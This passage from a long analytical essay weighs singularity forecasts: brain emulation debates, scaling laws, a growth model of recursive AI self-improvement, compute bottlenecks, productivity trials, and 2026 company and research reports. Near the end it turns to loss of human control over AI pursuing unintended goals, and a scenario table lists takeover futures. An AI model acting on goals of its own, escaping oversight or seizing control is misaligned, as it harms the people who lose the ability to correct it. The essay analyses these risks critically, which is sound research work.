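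Kurzweil is right that a short recipe can produce something very complicated. The program that trains a language model can be quite short, while the trained model may contain hundreds of billions of numbers. But the people who wrote the program can't explain most of those numbers, so a short recipe doesn't make the result easy to understand. The genome argument also seems to favor building a simple learner and training it over Kurzweil's route of scanning an adult brain. If the genome holds so little information, most of what is in an adult brain must come from growth and experience.

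### McDermott's objections and Goertzel's reply

Proulx lists three objections that Goertzel took from Drew McDermott's critique, *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The first is that Kurzweil offers no proof that a singularity is upon us. The second is that even if researchers scanned a brain into a computer, they still wouldn't understand human intelligence. The third is that it is unrealistic to expect machines to keep improving their abilities without limit. The third concerns what would happen after machines reached the human level, so it has no bearing on how they would get there.

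Goertzel replied in the same journal a year later with *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*. He conceded that Kurzweil had no proof but maintained that a singularity was a serious possibility. We can't expect proof of any forecast about technology, but Kurzweil had given dates, so he needed evidence that each step he described would probably succeed on schedule.

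McDermott's objection about understanding is weaker than it looks as an argument against human-level AI. If an emulation of an ordinary adult worked, it would be a human-level AI, whether or not anyone understood it. Not understanding it would be a bigger problem at the third and fourth steps, where Kurzweil needs principles that engineers can improve on. Even there, a working emulation would help, because researchers could pause it, copy it and change one part at a time, none of which they can do with a living brain. The objection would be much stronger if researchers had to understand the brain before they could get an emulation to work.

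Goertzel himself also objected that Kurzweil estimated how likely his singularity was and when it would come, but gave no confidence intervals. Goertzel thought he should have, because people tend to be overconfident. Without intervals, the forecast is hard to judge. If human-level AI first arrived in 2040, that would refute a forecast of "2029, give or take two years" but be consistent with "2029, give or take thirty years."

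Goertzel preferred to approach a question this uncertain with scenario analysis, in which experts describe several specific futures instead of predicting one. He listed three broad kinds of future, then six versions of the singularity.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Steady incremental progress | AI improves gradually, without a sudden break |
| Dead end | Research stalls before it reaches AGI |
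| AGI-based singularity | AGI arrives and leads to radical change |
| – Skynet | Machines turn against humanity, as in the *Terminator* films |
| – Kurzweil | People and machines merge |
| – Sysop | A superhuman AI acts as the world's system operator and keeps people safe |
| – AI Big Brother | A powerful AI watches over human society |
| – Singularity Steward | An AI guides humanity through the transition |
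| – Coherent extrapolated volition | An AI works out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, and acts on it |

The list is a useful reminder that Kurzweil's happy merger is one outcome among many. But it describes where the world might end up more than how machines would become intelligent, and most of these futures could follow from any of the three routes. The scenarios also don't supply the missing confidence intervals, because people can describe a future without knowing how probable it is.

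### Talking parrots

Goertzel thought brain emulation was plausible but expected that engineers could reach AGI sooner with a design not modelled on the human brain. He imagined AI systems that learn by controlling characters in virtual worlds, such as a flock of talking parrots in Second Life, an online world popular at the time. Each parrot would have its own knowledge and habits, a program for learning language from context, and a built-in motive to use words correctly. The parrots would learn language by chatting with thousands of human players. Later characters, perhaps babies, would explore their surroundings and pursue goals. They would lack the innate biases that help a human child learn, but would have thousands of teachers to make up for it.

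This forecast was more accurate than the parrot example might suggest. Language models do learn from a huge number of people, and they did so before anyone emulated a human brain. But Goertzel was wrong about how AI would learn from people. The models learned from text that people had already written for one another, and they didn't need a virtual body to do it.

The designs he preferred have made less progress. Goertzel (2014) divides AGI designs into four families. Symbolic designs reason with explicit rules, while emergentist designs rely on intelligence emerging from networks of simple units. Hybrid designs combine the two, and universalist designs start from a mathematical ideal of intelligence, which researchers then try to make practical. In *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu acknowledge that the complex designs intended to produce AGI were still "partially implemented and inadequately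 tested". So the engineering route, much like Kurzweil's, offered a plan for a mind but little evidence that the plan would work at full scale.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who had put a fortune into brain research, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* presents their essay as an argument by elimination. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and the software has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045, so they expected no singularity by then.

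Their main reason is what they call the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it, so progress slows. Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, quotes their claim that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Kling thinks the same is true of cancer and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that the world looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Another replied that Newton had revealed complexity nobody knew was there. The brake is a tendency rather than a law, because a good theory can suddenly replace many special cases.

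Allen and Greaves compared duplicating a brain to simulating a bird. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their argument that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't a working model of its flight. A modeller also has to know how the parts behave together. This is the stronger version of McDermott's objection, since it implies that without some understanding the emulation wouldn't even run properly.

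Kurzweil (2011) answered within days in *Kurzweil Responds*. He complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* and had cited only the 2001 essay. He said he had written the book to respond to exactly these criticisms, including the claims that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated.

On software, he cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The example refutes the idea that software never improves. But engineers knew precisely what a solution to that problem would look like, and nobody knew what one would look like for common sense.

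Kurzweil used the genome again to answer Allen and Greaves's claim that evolution and the environment had individually refined every structure and neural circuit in the brain. He said this was impossible, because a brain with trillions of separately designed connections would need far more design information than the genome can hold. He is right that evolution can't have specified every connection, but he is less convincing about the environment, because a lifetime of experience can refine circuits that the genome only roughly lays out.

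Cannon (2011) gave a different reply in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. Whether that is true of brains depends on how much a scan leaves out, which neither side could measure in 2011. AI Impacts makes a similar criticism of Allen and Greaves's whole essay. The essay describes progress as slow and the distance as great, but without comparable measurements of the two, nobody can tell whether researchers would cover that distance by 2045.

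### Horgan's objection and the evidence from neuroscience

The science writer John Horgan had raised a similar objection in *Singularity Schtick* (Scientific American, 2010). Kurzweil had claimed that the brain was "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears". Horgan replied that for a decade or two, neuroscience and genetics had mainly been finding more and more complexity. Ten years after the first draft of the human genome, medicine had seen little of the promised benefit, and trials of Alzheimer's treatments had mostly failed.

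The usual reply is that a brain region can be simpler than the neurons inside it. *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* makes this argument and adds that researchers already had effective models of several dozen regions. The reply is reasonable in principle, since a programmer can ignore nearly all of the difficult physics of a transistor. Horgan's medical examples are also poor evidence about AI, because curing a diseased brain may require details that an engineer can leave out. But the reply assumes that researchers can tell which details to leave out, and their record on that is discouraging.

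In 1986, biologists published a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 nerve cells. Twenty-seven years later, Koch wrote in a review of another Kurzweil book that even this worm was "for now beyond the ability of computational neuroscience to comprehend", as Vice's *Here's Your Ray Kurzweil Grain of Salt* quotes him. He called Kurzweil's claim that people would soon figure out the human brain "complete bosh". Koch was then chief scientific officer of Allen's brain institute, so he was not independent of Allen, but the long failure to understand the worm is documented.

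Researchers have mapped brains faster than they have learned to understand them. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. That is roughly 460 times as many as the worm has, which works out to one doubling every 4.3 years. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at the same pace the first complete human diagram would arrive in about 2107. Two data points are a very weak basis for a trend, and better microscopes and software could bring the date forward by decades. But Kurzweil expected scans to yield a working model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and they are still far from doing so.

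The fly also gives Cannon some support. Researchers used its diagram to build a simple simulation, which correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to taste and help start feeding. They did this without a general theory of the fly's mind. Predicting a few reflexes is far from emulating everything a fly does, let alone emulating a person, but Allen and Greaves were probably wrong if they thought a diagram was useless until somebody understood the whole system.

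### How the capable systems arrived

During this argument, neural networks opened up a third route. Kautz (2023), in *Machines Like Us*, writes that symbolic AI dominated the field until 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet easily won a contest for recognising objects in images. Neural networks later succeeded at speech recognition and Go, and then at language. Their designers had borrowed the rough idea of connected units from the brain decades earlier, but they hadn't scanned a brain and had no finished theory of intelligence.

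Few people had expected a single approach to produce systems that can write working software and help prove theorems. In a survey by Baum, Goertzel and a third author (2011), most of the experts favoured integrating several techniques. They were also sceptical about massive funding, especially if it went to only a few approaches. Companies later built such systems by spending enormous sums mainly on one approach.

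Scaled learning also supplied part of the link that Kurzweil's argument lacked. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, falls smoothly as training uses more computing power. Their relationship is approximately

L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05,

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times as much, which is about a million. Later work revised the numbers and added a floor.

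With a formula like this, a forecaster can convert a trend in computing power into a trend in how well models predict. No formula yet converts prediction into particular abilities, so Pachocki could report OpenAI's prediction losses but not say which abilities would appear at the next one. About half of the link from hardware to human-level AI is therefore in place, whereas almost none of it was in 2005.

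Kurzweil estimated that a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, or about 6 × 10²⁴ in twenty years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used roughly three times as many, about 2 × 10²⁵, to train GPT-4. The similarity could easily be a coincidence, because estimates of the brain's computing power vary by several orders of magnitude. The training run also cost tens of millions of dollars, while Kurzweil's prediction was about a $1,000 computer. Still, the similarity gives some support to his view that machines would begin to show broad abilities when their computing power was near a brain's.

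### Which premises have weakened

The premise that has most clearly weakened is Allen and Greaves's claim that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity" (quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of arguments). Nobody has that understanding, yet machines now do a great deal of work that once seemed to require it. The premise might still be true, since current software hasn't sparked a singularity either. But it was persuasive in 2011 because AI built without such an understanding was brittle and narrow, and AI is now much less so.

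Allen doubted that an AI program could infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. A reader replying in the forum thread *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* thought strong AI would probably not be far off by the time a machine could do that. Ordinary chatbots have been able to make this inference for years, but people still disagree about whether strong AI has followed, so the example was a poor test of general intelligence.

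One of Kurzweil's premises hasn't held up either. He said the software would come from reverse engineering the brain, but so far that work has contributed little beyond early inspiration. McDermott and Horgan were right to doubt that neuroscience would produce the software in time. Their doubt doesn't support the wider conclusion that AI would stay far from human ability, because that would follow only if reverse engineering the brain were the only way to get the software.

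Goertzel was right that a machine unlike a human might reach human-level AI first, but so far he has been wrong about how much of its mind engineers would have to design. Later developments also count against the common idea that people must know how to do something before a machine can do it. In his 2006 talk, Kurzweil mentioned Marvin Minsky's point that nobody could yet tell a machine how to tie shoelaces. In 2024 a two-armed robot from Google DeepMind tied a shoelace after learning from human demonstrations, without anyone telling it how in Minsky's sense.

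### Objections that survive in a new form

McDermott's objection about understanding applies almost word for word to trained models. Engineers can read every number in a language model and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. They have built more capable models anyway, but without knowing why a model works, they have trouble predicting where it will fail and have to improve it largely by trial and error.

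His complaint that there is no proof still holds too. Researchers found the relationship between computing power and loss in experiments, and nobody has derived from it that a large enough model would match people at everything. Today's forecasts use much better measurements than Kurzweil had in 2005, so they rely less on judgement, but forecasters still need judgement to get from those measurements to human-level AI. Goertzel's request for confidence intervals is therefore as fair now as it was then.

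Horgan is also cautious because he recalls an earlier forecast. Early in his career, he edited an article in which the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth predicted that AI would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance. Mind Matters' *Why Did a Prominent Science Writer Come To Doubt the AI Takeover?* (2021) reports that this was one reason he endorsed a new book critical of AI's claims. The forecast dates from a time when AI programs relied on hand-written rules, so its failure is weak evidence about trained models, which have already done things those programs never could. It is better evidence that forecasters can mistake a promising method for a finished one.

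The complexity brake has changed the most. Allen and Greaves expected the difficulty of understanding the brain to slow progress, but engineers have advanced without understanding it. The 2020 formula implies a different brake, because each further 11 per cent reduction in the loss takes ten times as much computation as the last. Developers have kept improving their systems by spending more money, finding better algorithms, and adding training on reasoning, which the formula doesn't cover. Spending and electricity use can't grow tenfold indefinitely, so anyone who bases a forecast on scaling also has to assume that researchers, human or artificial, will keep finding better methods.

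## How to check whether self-improvement would run away

A better AI system would do AI research faster, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Self-improvement could therefore speed up or slow down, though Good was sure it would end in an explosion. Economists have a standard model for comparing the two effects.

### The growth model

Let S be software ability, meaning how much an AI system can do on a fixed amount of hardware, and let R be research effort. The model is

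growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β).

- c is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. A lower value means that they partly duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI instead does all of it, and software twice as good does twice as much research, then R rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). That rate increases as the software improves if λ is larger than β, meaning that the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1.

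Suppose the first doubling of S takes four months, β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6. Doubling S also doubles R, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, about 1.52. But improvements are now harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^0.5, about 1.41. The growth rate ends up 7 per cent higher, so the next doubling takes 93 per cent as long.

| λ | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | All doublings together |
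|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 107% | 7.5 months | 56 months | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 4 months | 40 months | no limit |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 93% | 2.1 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 81% | 0.6 months | 19 months | 21 months |

When r is above 1, the model fits infinitely many doublings into a finite time, as any hyperbolic curve does. Real software can't become infinitely good, so the model must stop being accurate before the dates in the last column.

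The column for the first ten doublings is more useful. Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times better, and they take less than five years even when r is 0.8. So an r below 1 rules out a runaway loop but not several years of very fast progress.

Full automation could also cause a sudden jump in R at the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate the size of this jump by dividing the roughly 10¹³ tokens OpenAI can generate in a day by the 500,000 a model uses on a task that would take a researcher a day. The result is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's.

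### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software efficiency doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, r would be about 1.5. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for Epoch AI, uses the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Its central estimates for three fields range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent interval for language models runs from about 1.1 to 3.2, but the intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning start well below 1.

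Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times faster than today, so a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. About two months later, S would become infinite. They accept that the model breaks down in the limit.

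The λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though Chan and colleagues expect researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, while r depends only on their ratio. If both were half as large, r would be the same, but progress would take 32 months to become ten times faster. We can estimate the ratio much better than the difference from historical data on steady growth, so the estimate of about 17 months is less reliable than the conclusion that r is probably above 1.

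Even the estimate of r changes when Ho and Whitfill measure research effort differently. After ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency across the field roughly tripled each year. If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, the combined inputs grew slightly faster than efficiency, and r is about 0.96.

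Both measures leave out research that spills over from elsewhere. For example, language models use "residual connections", which came largely from computer vision. Neither papers on language nor OpenAI's payroll includes the work behind that idea. If academic research grew more slowly than the companies did, as Ho and Whitfill suspect, including it would raise r. But computing power grew quickly over the same years. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have required the extra hardware, which would make these estimates of r too high.

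The optimistic studies also share much of their evidence. In 2025 Eth and Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that software had probably been improving faster than research effort was growing. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, say that their simulation and Eth and Davidson's report both rely heavily on the same set of estimates from 2024. The agreement between the two studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

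### The dispute over computing power

The simple model treats research effort as a single quantity, but AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as time to think. If AI multiplied the thinking but the number of chips stayed the same, researchers might just wait longer to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ, or sigma) between computing power and research labour, the same kind of measure that Nordhaus used for capital and labour. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits what the other can add. In the simplest version of this second case, with equal weight on each input and a fixed stock of chips, even unlimited research labour could multiply the speed of progress by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

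| σ | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | none |

The first row matches the cap of about 30 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which also quotes Epoch AI's view that any acceleration would last only until computing power ran short. That view is correct if the inputs are complements, but the cap may not be very reassuring, because a lab working 30 times faster would do two and a half years of research in a month.

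In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at leading AI companies from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. If a company buys much more computing power when it gets cheaper relative to researchers, the two are probably substitutes. In their baseline model, labour and computing power were strong substitutes, which supports an explosion. Their second model assumed that experiments at the frontier need more computing power as models grow. In that model σ was close to zero, which would rule out an explosion.

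Ho and Whitfill also work out an intermediate case, where σ is 1. Extra labour then always helps, but only in proportion to labour's share of research spending, which they guess is about a third. That cuts their estimates of r from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, so the loop would slow down.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips could support more and more experiments. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, the computing power needed to get the same results from running a leading image-recognition program fell by a factor of 18. Chan and colleagues point out that this doesn't help if experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for both in the same proportion.

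The main disagreement, then, is whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The scaling formulas from the last section suggest that they sometimes can, since researchers used small models to predict the loss of much larger ones. But the benefits of the most valuable methods may appear only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithms for pretraining improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. It also cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and other work besides final training runs, which suggests that the company values experiments highly.

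A company could settle much of this by giving research teams random amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, a survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Managers' guesses would be poor evidence, but almost no other evidence exists.

### Work that AI can't speed up

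People may remain better at some parts of research for a long time. If those parts take up 5 per cent of a project's time and have to be done one after another, the project can't go more than 20 times faster, however fast AI does the rest.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better technology separately. Efficiency lets the same chips do more AI research, while capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The model treats research tasks as complements, so efficiency alone would eventually stop helping, and a lasting acceleration would depend on how fast the human share shrank. The model leaves out, by design, limits on computing power for training and experiments, so its results can't settle the dispute with Whitfill and Wu.

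Nathan Lambert, who is sceptical of a rapid explosion, argues in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that AI is getting better at many tasks at once instead of becoming superhuman at a few. He expects this to limit AI's effect on research. AI will soon succeed 95 per cent of the time at tasks it used to complete 1 to 5 per cent of the time, he thinks, but without the kind of intelligence that transforms a field. A researcher might object that going from 5 to 95 per cent reliability on most research tasks would transform her field.

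Cunningham and colleagues describe another way the loop could stall, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose training needs two processes, each accounting for half the cost. If AI made one of them free, the total cost would fall by only half, and the loop would then stop unless AI could also improve the other process. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. If a program uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, its efficiency can at most double. An outsider who saw only the start of a spurt could easily mistake it for an explosion.

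Research also takes time, and leading companies' training runs can last three months or more. In the table above, the third doubling takes only 2.6 months when r is 1.6. If no doubling could take less than three months, the first ten would need 31 months instead of 19. Developers can partly avoid this delay by training an existing model further, but Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how much that would help.

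### Chollet's case against an explosion

François Chollet's 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* makes three main arguments. The first is that intelligence is always suited to particular problems and surroundings. A human brain depends on a human body and culture, so improving the brain alone would achieve little. The second is that no person has ever designed a mind more intelligent than their own. Civilisation as a whole creates new technology, using knowledge built up over many generations, and a single machine would be no better placed than a single person to design a smarter mind. The third is that self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. Science produces tools that help with more science, but it takes ever more scientists and money to keep progress steady.

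Yudkowsky answered the first argument the same year. He argued that humans and chimpanzees can share an environment, yet only humans build rockets, so brains must matter a great deal. His reply seems right, but we can't infer from it how much a brain better than a human one would add.

The second argument works against the idea of a lone machine rewriting itself, which few people now expect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the self-improvement loop can run through a research organisation of AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers. Millions of AI agents doing research, able to read everything people had written, would have much of what Chollet thinks a single machine would lack.

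Chollet's third argument is the best of the three because it is about β. Improvements do get harder to find, and steady progress has needed a growing research effort. But the supply of researchers has always depended on population and schooling, so R hardly rises with S. His examples therefore show what happens when R depends only weakly on S, while supporters of an explosion expect AI to make that dependence strong.

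### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

- A claim about extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find.
- Any process that speeds up in some places runs into bottlenecks in others.
- Physics and the supply of resources limit growth.
- Exponential growth in hardware has often produced only steady gains in performance.

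His best-known evidence for the second reason comes from computer chips, where Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The figure sounds discouraging, but the growth model leads to a different conclusion. Multiplying the research effort by 18 means doubling it about four times. Over the same period the density of chips doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5. Ideas can get much harder to find while r stays far above 1. (The estimate of research effort came from spending, which includes equipment as well as people. AI might replace the people without replacing the equipment, so the figure for chips doesn't carry over directly to software.)

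Thorstad's fifth reason depends on how people measure performance. Chess programs have gained rating points fairly steadily as computing power grew exponentially. But the rating scale is logarithmic. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. It isn't clear whether ratings or odds better reflect intelligence. Ho and Whitfill face the same problem with research, because nobody knows whether a researcher who is twice as clever is worth two ordinary researchers or two hundred.

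The first and third reasons are harder to answer. The estimates of r come from a few years of data and use a model that economists developed for growth of a few per cent a year. An explosion would involve growth hundreds of times faster. The bottlenecks are real, as the dispute over experiments shows. Thorstad gives good reasons not to assume that automation would lead to an explosion, but he doesn't show that r is below 1.

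### Loosemore and Goertzel's case for an explosion

Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel argue the opposite in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*. They define an explosion as roughly a thousand years of new science and technology in a single year. It would start with an AI system that is about as good as its designers and understands its own design. Engineers could copy the system as soon as it worked and run the copies on faster hardware, whereas a human expert takes decades to raise and train.

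Loosemore and Goertzel consider what might stop self-improvement from running away, including money, hardware, software complexity, slow communication between machines and the time experiments take. They argue that better thinkers would need fewer experiments, could run many at once, and could replace some with simulations.

This method suits the question well, because an explosion requires overcoming every important bottleneck. But they had no measurements, so their answers show only that each bottleneck could be overcome, not that it probably would be. Their answer on experiments is, in effect, that thinking can substitute for computing power, which Whitfill and Wu could not establish fourteen years later. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI has since questioned the idea of running many experiments at once. In his model, as Ho and Whitfill describe it, the current quality of the software limits how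 much extra research can help at any one time. That fits the common experience that some discoveries can't be made until others have been.

A thousandfold speed-up is also a demanding definition of an "intelligence explosion". Chan and colleagues would count years of progress in a few months as an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for growth that reaches infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for a loop that keeps speeding up without more staff or computing power. Because definitions differ, two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to expect an intelligence explosion.

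### Trials of developer productivity

The arguments so far concern what would happen after AI took over the research, but measurements can show how much it helps now. The most careful early measurement came from METR, which ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers in 2025. They worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19 per cent longer with AI. They had expected it to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20 per cent.

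METR published results from a follow-up trial in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial were about 18 per cent faster with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent faster, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers refused to join the trial or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial missed the work where AI helped most.

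The first trial is too old to tell us much about the tools of late 2026, but it still gives us reason to be cautious about surveys, because the programmers were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower. In a METR survey from May 2026, technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4 times in a survey the company published with Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think Anthropic's figure is very likely too high.

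### What the companies report

Most other evidence about AI doing AI research comes from the companies that sell the AI. Chan et al. and Cunningham et al. collect the main figures.

| Measure | Reported change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code at Anthropic that AI wrote | From a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Counts code, not progress |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Up about eightfold from 2024 to spring 2026 | AI may write more lines than a job needs |
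| How often Claude made better research decisions than people | From 50% for the 2025 models to 64% in April 2026 | Covers single decisions, not whole projects |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March to 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing power that ran coding models | Up 100-fold in six months, as of July 2026 | Shows use, not results |

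All five are self-reported, but they point the same way, and it would be surprising if all of them were badly wrong. However, they measure how much of the work AI does, and a company could hand over most of its work to AI without speeding up much if the remaining work was the slow part. The 26 per cent figure has another problem, because the work people are willing to delegate is probably easier than average.

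In the September report that gave the 26 per cent figure, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025, but the low end of its interval was 1.5 times, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. METR's result deserves more weight than Anthropic's own because METR is an outside organisation, although it relied partly on what Anthropic chose to share.

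Even a clear doubling of the pace would not show that the loop can run by itself, because Anthropic was also adding staff and computing power. An acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue without those additions.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure exactly that. They multiply three numbers, one for each step of the loop:

1. **From research effort to better algorithms.** Algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling the effort doubles the efficiency of the algorithms.
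2. **From better algorithms to more capable AI.** Doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
3. **From more capable AI to more research effort.** Those 4.5 points have to double research effort again for the loop to sustain itself. That works out at about 15 per cent more effort for each point.

They know least about the third number, which they estimate from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers no clear benefit. If the staff's figure of a fourfold productivity gain is right, productivity rose by about 9 per cent for each point. A gain of 4.5 points would then increase research effort by about 48 per cent, but the loop needs it to double. To reach that threshold over the 16 points, AI would have had to make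 researchers roughly ten times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. The first part of this conclusion is fairly safe because the most doubtful input, the figure of 4 times, is probably too high. METR's survey range of 1.4 to 2 times would give only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Programming is also only part of research, so making programmers faster increases the total research effort by less than that.

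The second half matters more for forecasts. The 9 per cent is an average over a period when AI went from barely helping to doing much of the work, so the latest points on the index may have been worth more than the early ones. The 15 per cent threshold could also have changed, because it relies on a 2024 estimate of how fast algorithms improve, from before OpenAI's 100-fold increase in its use of coding models. If research effort is now growing much faster but algorithms aren't improving much faster, the return on research is lower and the threshold is higher than 15 per cent.

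The loop could also pass the threshold for only some abilities. AI might get better and better at optimising code and proving theorems, where a program can check the answer, while its usefulness in messier work improves slowly. Progress would then look much more dramatic in an AI company than in a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

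### The September 2026 warning

The paper by Chan and colleagues attracted attention mainly because of who wrote it. The 21 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) notes that Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity. Their employers would gain if people believed AI was about to become enormously powerful, but the paper asks governments to supervise those employers more closely, including by putting auditors inside the companies and possibly by limiting how fast capabilities may grow.

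The paper is more cautious than its title may suggest. It predicts that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. It claims only that an explosion could follow by a coherent path that is consistent with the evidence. It describes the evidence on computing power as mixed, and says there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. It also acknowledges that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold for an explosion, but says newer systems are probably getting close. It cites Cunningham and colleagues for the threshold, so the two papers aren't independent on that point.

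Both papers ask the companies for much the same data, starting with how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Knowing the share spent on running those systems would help to estimate the least reliable number in the calculation, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on that share from any company.

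## How to check whether one system would pull ahead and act alone

The full singularity forecast also claims that one system would gain a lasting lead and that it would act on goals of its own. Both claims would remain open questions even if AI research sped up enormously. People often merge them by imagining a single machine that takes over the world. Sam Altman treated them separately in September 2026, when he warned, according to Free Press Journal, that people could lose control of the future to AI and that power could become concentrated in one person or company.

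A company with obedient AI that was years ahead of everyone else's could dominate its rivals, and perhaps governments. People could also lose control of AI without any one system pulling ahead, if a thousand evenly matched systems pursued goals that nobody intended.

### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

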